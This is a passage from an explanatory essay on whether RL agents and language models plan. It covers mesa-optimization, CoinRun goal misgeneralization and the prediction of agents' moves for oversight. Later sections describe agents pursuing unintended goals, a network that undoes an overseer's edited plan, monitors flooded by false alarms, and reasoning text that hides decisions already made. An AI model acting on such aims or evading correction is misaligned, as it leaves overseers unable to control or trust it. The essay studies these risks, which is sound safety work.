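Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems learnable. They tested a model 256 times on each problem to find the limit of its ability. They then showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A few demonstrations were enough to make further learning possible, but some of the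 new reasoning came from the stronger model, so the result is weaker evidence about what reward alone can do.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much success a model needs to see. They built a world of simple text puzzles and trained small language models only on games from it. A key normally opens a locked chest on 80% of tries, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

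When the training games included the switch from key to hammer often enough, reinforcement learning improved the models' timing. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure with the key, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. When the training games hardly ever included the switch at the right time, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, because using the key kept earning rewards.

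Between these extremes, a training run almost always learned to switch for all nine rules tested or for none. The best predictor of whether a run learned was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch, with 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. The researchers then retested a switch that had been too rare for any run to learn, with four or eight times as much training. The expected number of groups predicted that 15.1 of the 20 runs would succeed, and 15 did.

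Suppose a base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and trains in groups of 16. About 1.6% of groups will contain a success, so it will need about 2,200 groups for an even chance of learning. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it will need about 2.2 million groups. The threshold varies with the training method, and these were tiny models, but the problem is the same one the DQN had in Montezuma's Revenge. A skill that looks impossible to learn may only need more attempts, or a better way of reaching the first few successes.

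*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps to reconcile the conflicting studies. It argues that the effect of reinforcement learning can't be predicted without knowing what the base model can do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reward can make them common. If it knows the separate steps but rarely combines them, reward may teach the combination, but only if complete solutions appear during training. If it lacks the steps, it probably needs other training first. In small artificial tasks, Qu found that models which could perform every step reliably still failed to learn the combination when they never happened to produce it. A modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this.

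### Planning before writing a word

Language models plan most visibly in written reasoning, but some planning takes place inside the network before the model writes anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end that line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

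The researchers also changed this activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though the line no longer rhymed. The intended word therefore influenced the words that came before it, much as the stored routes in the DRC influenced its moves.

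This is good evidence that the model looks ahead, but over a short distance and towards a single word. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence also doesn't show that reward produced the ability. Working out the rhyme early helps a model predict poems, so pretraining could have been enough.

### Mazes and games that don't wait

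Mazes bring the question closer to the tasks in Atari and Sokoban. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes Ariadne, a model that takes images and text as input and was trained by reinforcement learning to find routes through mazes. The base model solved less than 1% of mazes whose routes had more than two steps or one turn. After training, Ariadne could handle routes of about six steps, and it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. Its limit was around eight steps or four turns.

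Training with reward let Ariadne plan longer routes, but it didn't produce a procedure that works at any length. The DRC also lost its routes on large boards, but researchers found the cause and partly fixed it. No similar explanation is available for Ariadne, so its limit could come from poor perception of the maze as well as from poor planning.

Written deliberation also takes time. The worked maths solutions that DeepSeek later collected from its models averaged about 6,100 tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second would take about a minute to write one, and the DQN makes 900 decisions in that time. If an emulator waits for each move, long reasoning only makes the game slow and expensive to play. In a game that keeps running, the model would respond too late to hit the ball. A language model could still use its reasoning to choose a strategy and leave the individual moves to a fast reactive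 policy.

### What the newest models leave open

Current models can do far longer tasks than those in most of these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown quickly since.

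A long task doesn't always require a long plan. A programmer can run some code, read the error message, fix the error and run the code again, responding each time to what is on the screen. Pengi also completed long sequences of actions this way. Software suits this approach because most mistakes are easy to undo, which was one of Kirsh's two conditions for acting successfully without looking ahead. Long tasks require more than quick reactions, since the model has to keep track of its goal and choose what to do next, but a time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead the model looked.

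A mathematical proof is better evidence of sustained reasoning, because the whole argument fails if one essential step is wrong. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, according to Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The problems were new, so the model can't have copied the answers from its pretraining text.

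These results show that language models can now solve problems that require long, original reasoning. They don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because the leading laboratories don't publish full details of their training. The progress may have come from better pretraining text, worked solutions from people or other models, rewards for intermediate steps, or more computation when answering. Developers may also have used search to produce training examples. In that case, the finished model would have learned partly from a planner, as AlphaZero's network did, and would be a poor test of what trial and error can teach by itself.

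People outside these companies also can't repeat Yue and colleagues' test on the newest systems, because it requires the base model as well as the trained one. They therefore can't tell whether those base models would ever find such proofs in a large number of attempts. The experiments that compare models before and after training mostly use much smaller models and far less training. They support the claim that reward can make a model reason well reliably when it previously did so only occasionally, and can sometimes teach it a procedure it could not carry out before. It is unknown whether this is also true of the strongest models.

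## Why does it matter for safety whether a policy plans?

A policy that plans can act sensibly in situations it never met in training. This is useful if it plans towards what its designers wanted, but if it plans towards something else, it could become very good at achieving that instead. Training on reward doesn't rule this out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective might differ from the reward.

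### How training could produce a planner with the wrong aim

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans, outputs or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Reinforcement learning is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn more reward. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. They call a network that learns to search in this way a mesa-optimizer.

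Training is based on a network's results, so it can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same actions. In one example, pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later. If the reward depends on the lamp, a network that aims to light the lamp and one that aims to press the button will behave identically. Their behavior would differ only if somebody disconnected the button. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, notes that the same problem could arise in any flexible network trained by gradual adjustment, including one that predicts the next word.

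Hubinger and colleagues used a toy calculation to explain why training might favour a network that searches. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the network does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and teaching it to do so costs f(x), then each situation gets

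(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose it takes 500 bits to teach a network to do 10 bits of searching. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits for each and a network with search gets 60. With 100 kinds, the network without search gets 10 and the one with search gets 15. Search helps when situations vary a lot, because the training bits are divided among all of them, whereas a search applies all its bits to the current one.

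Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that this model makes questionable assumptions. It also leaves open whether ordinary training can find a search procedure, since a partial one may be useless. They expected memory to make learned search more likely and a penalty on computing time to make it less likely. They also guessed that a DQN good at chess would have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela's network, which fits this guess, though that network learned by imitating searches.

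### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and made their way competently to the end of the level.

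Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it seems to pursue a different goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, which can cause accidents, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach much worse outcomes.

Planning could make this problem worse. Suppose a planner aims to reach the right-hand end and meets a pit unlike any in training. It can predict where each jump would land, find a way across and carry on past the coin. A reactive policy with the same aim is more likely to fall in, and people can easily notice an agent that keeps doing so. The DQN's score in Kangaroo collapsed in a similar way once the game's usual enemies were gone.

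The CoinRun agents had no built-in search or memory, yet they pursued the wrong goal through levels they had never seen. They had trained on such varied levels that their learned responses worked in new ones. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. CoinRun therefore illustrates the danger of a wrong goal, but it is not an example of a planner pursuing one. A planner might stay competent through larger changes in its environment.

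The agents also did not always fail visibly. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent reached the moved coin in 59% of levels, which looks like partial success. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin without seeking it, reached it in 55.5%. The difference might come just from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

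Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. However, the researchers already knew which two aims they needed to separate. In a complicated task, people may not notice that two possible aims always go together.

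### Can a policy be dangerous without searching?

*Malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an imaginary lunar lander. Every landing pad in training is red, and the lander learns three rules: steer left if the red ground is to the left, right if it is to the right, and descend if it is directly below. If, after training, the pads are blue and a crater is red, the lander will guide itself smoothly into the crater without ever comparing possible courses of action.

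The post argues that a much more capable agent could have the same structure. Its rules might call on powerful routines, some of which search, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A mistake could then lie in the rule that chose Paris, even if the search worked perfectly.

Hubinger replied that such an agent has an objective made of several pieces, which researchers could still understand if the pieces were fixed. An objective that changes as the agent reasons would be harder to understand. Hubinger also thought that an agent would need to search to become robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was unsure. The dispute affects how researchers should check agents for safety problems, because a method that assumes one stored objective could miss a set of separate rules.

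Langosco and colleagues found two aims in one CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for getting a coin. Their training method produces both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place with the highest estimate. The policy seemed to aim at moving right, while the estimate favoured being at the wall.

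Some researchers would therefore drop the requirement of internal search. One suggestion in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, another online discussion, is to keep talking about a network's goals while working out what a goal is. This approach covers more of the possible failures but gives less guidance about what to look for inside a network.

### What the Sokoban networks contribute

Planning also comes in degrees. In a 2024 study of the DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as forming several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They could use the network's memory to predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. But they found no record of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

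In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues called the same network, the DRC, a mesa-optimizer after tracing how its routes grow and compete. They compared the values in its path channels, which store the routes, to Q-values. The researchers knew more about the network by then, but whether the label fits also depends on how much evaluation a search must include, because the DRC evaluates its routes only crudely.

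The DRC is good evidence for the first part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that training can produce a planner nobody built in. It provides almost no evidence for the second part, that the planner's aim may differ from the reward, because it plans to put boxes on targets, which is what it was rewarded for. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels leave out the small penalty for each step, but they described this difference as benign.

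Neither their studies nor the one by Bush and colleagues trained the DRC on levels where pursuing a wrong goal would earn the same reward as pursuing the right one. An experiment could put all the targets against the right-hand wall during training, then move them and see where the planned routes lead. If the routes still led to the wall, the network would be planning towards the wrong goal.

### Predicting an agent's next moves

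A plan might be useful to an overseer even if nobody knows what goal it serves. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well they could predict the actions of four kinds of agent in Sokoban. They trained each agent for 25 million steps, then trained a separate network on up to 50,000 steps of the agent's play to predict its next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

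In the basic test, the predictor saw the board and the agent's current move. In the main test, it also received information from inside the agent:

| Agent | How it chooses moves | Extra information for the predictor | Effect on predicting moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search with a learned model | The line of play it explored most | From 40% to 87% correct |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a learned model | All the lines it imagined and a summary of its search | A similar gain |
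| DRC | No built-in model, but behaves like a planner | Its memory after each pass | A moderate gain |
| IMPALA | No built-in model and no memory | Its last convolutional layer | A moderate gain |

If mistakes on the five moves were independent, MuZero's improvement would mean that accuracy on each move rose from about 83% to about 97%. The prediction is still imperfect, partly because MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan.

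The results for the other two agents are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues suggested that the DRC's memory might contain plans or just describe the board in a way that is easier to learn from. IMPALA, which they classed as a non-planning agent, also became easier to predict, so improved prediction alone doesn't show that an agent plans. Since the DRC stores its plans as a map of arrows, a predictor may also need far more examples to turn them into the next five moves.

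Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would stand on a particular square within five steps. They picked an empty square at random and painted it blue, which had no effect on the game. Access to the plans of MuZero and Thinker improved the predictions, but the internal information from the DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the square didn't affect reward and so training didn't lead those agents to track it. This could be a serious limitation for an overseer, because an agent's internal plan may leave out a side effect that people care about if the reward never depended on it.

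Another way to predict an agent is to let a copy of it play inside a learned model of the game. For the DRC and IMPALA, this worked even better than reading the plans of the agents with built-in planning, because the model was very accurate. The researchers then made the game harder to model in three separate tests: they used a smaller model, cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or showed the agent slightly out of place. These changes generally reduced the accuracy of move predictions less when they came from plans than from simulation. An agent can follow a plan based on a poor model, but its copy may behave strangely when the simulated screens look unlike anything in training. Neither method was consistently better at predicting the event.

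### What an overseer could do with a plan

If an agent's plan is readable, an overseer could have time to stop the agent before it makes a move that can't be undone, such as pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban. The overseer wouldn't have to build an accurate simulator to predict the move.

Chung and colleagues noted that false alarms could make such a warning hard to use. Suppose one move in 10,000 is harmful, and a predictor catches 90% of harmful moves but also flags 1% of harmless ones. That gives about 110 false alarms for every real one. Stopping the agent at every alarm would make it almost useless, but an overseer who ignored most alarms would miss most of the harmful moves.

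A plan also doesn't always reveal an agent's aim. In the original CoinRun levels, the same route leads to the coin and the wall, so an overseer who read the plan could not tell which one the agent was after. The overseer would have to show the agent a level where the coin and the wall are in different places. Reading the agent's plan for that level could be safer than letting it act, but the overseer would still have to think of the right test.

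Editing a plan gives only limited control. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the DRC's plan to a worse one and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This ability is useful in a puzzle, but it could let an agent with a wrong aim undo an overseer's correction.

### Larger networks

Researchers have begun to look for plans in language models, but by the end of 2026 they had not decoded a plan as complete as the DRC's routes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier results from Sokoban and chess as "task-specific and horizon-bound", meaning each applies to one game and a limited number of moves.

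*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to the Sokoban experiments. It reports tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid. A small network could predict the model's next move from its internal activity 66% of the time, but its next five moves only 7% of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activity did contain some information about the route. Activity recorded after the model wrote its reasoning was better than earlier activity for predicting up to four moves, but worse for longer sequences.

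*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter test. A model counted as planning only if it represented a future word and that representation both caused the word and shaped the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

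Other researchers try to predict a decision without recovering a whole plan. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that reasoning models can encode a decision about using a tool before their written reasoning begins. The text may then justify a choice the model has already made, so an overseer who reads only the text could learn of the decision late. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), linear probes predicted how likely a model was to show a given behavior later, and they did better than guessing the average in every setting tested. Such predictions could warn an overseer, but the probes might be detecting a general tendency rather than a plan.

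Whether a policy plans matters for safety because a warning based on a tendency may fail when circumstances change. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can detect in a network from the places where changing that information alters the output. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds the requirement that the model must have worked out the possible future during the current decision. In its example, an agent at a junction might turn left because it compared two paths, used a stored response or followed a local rule. Even if researchers can read "left" inside the network before the agent turns, they still have to find out which of these produced it.
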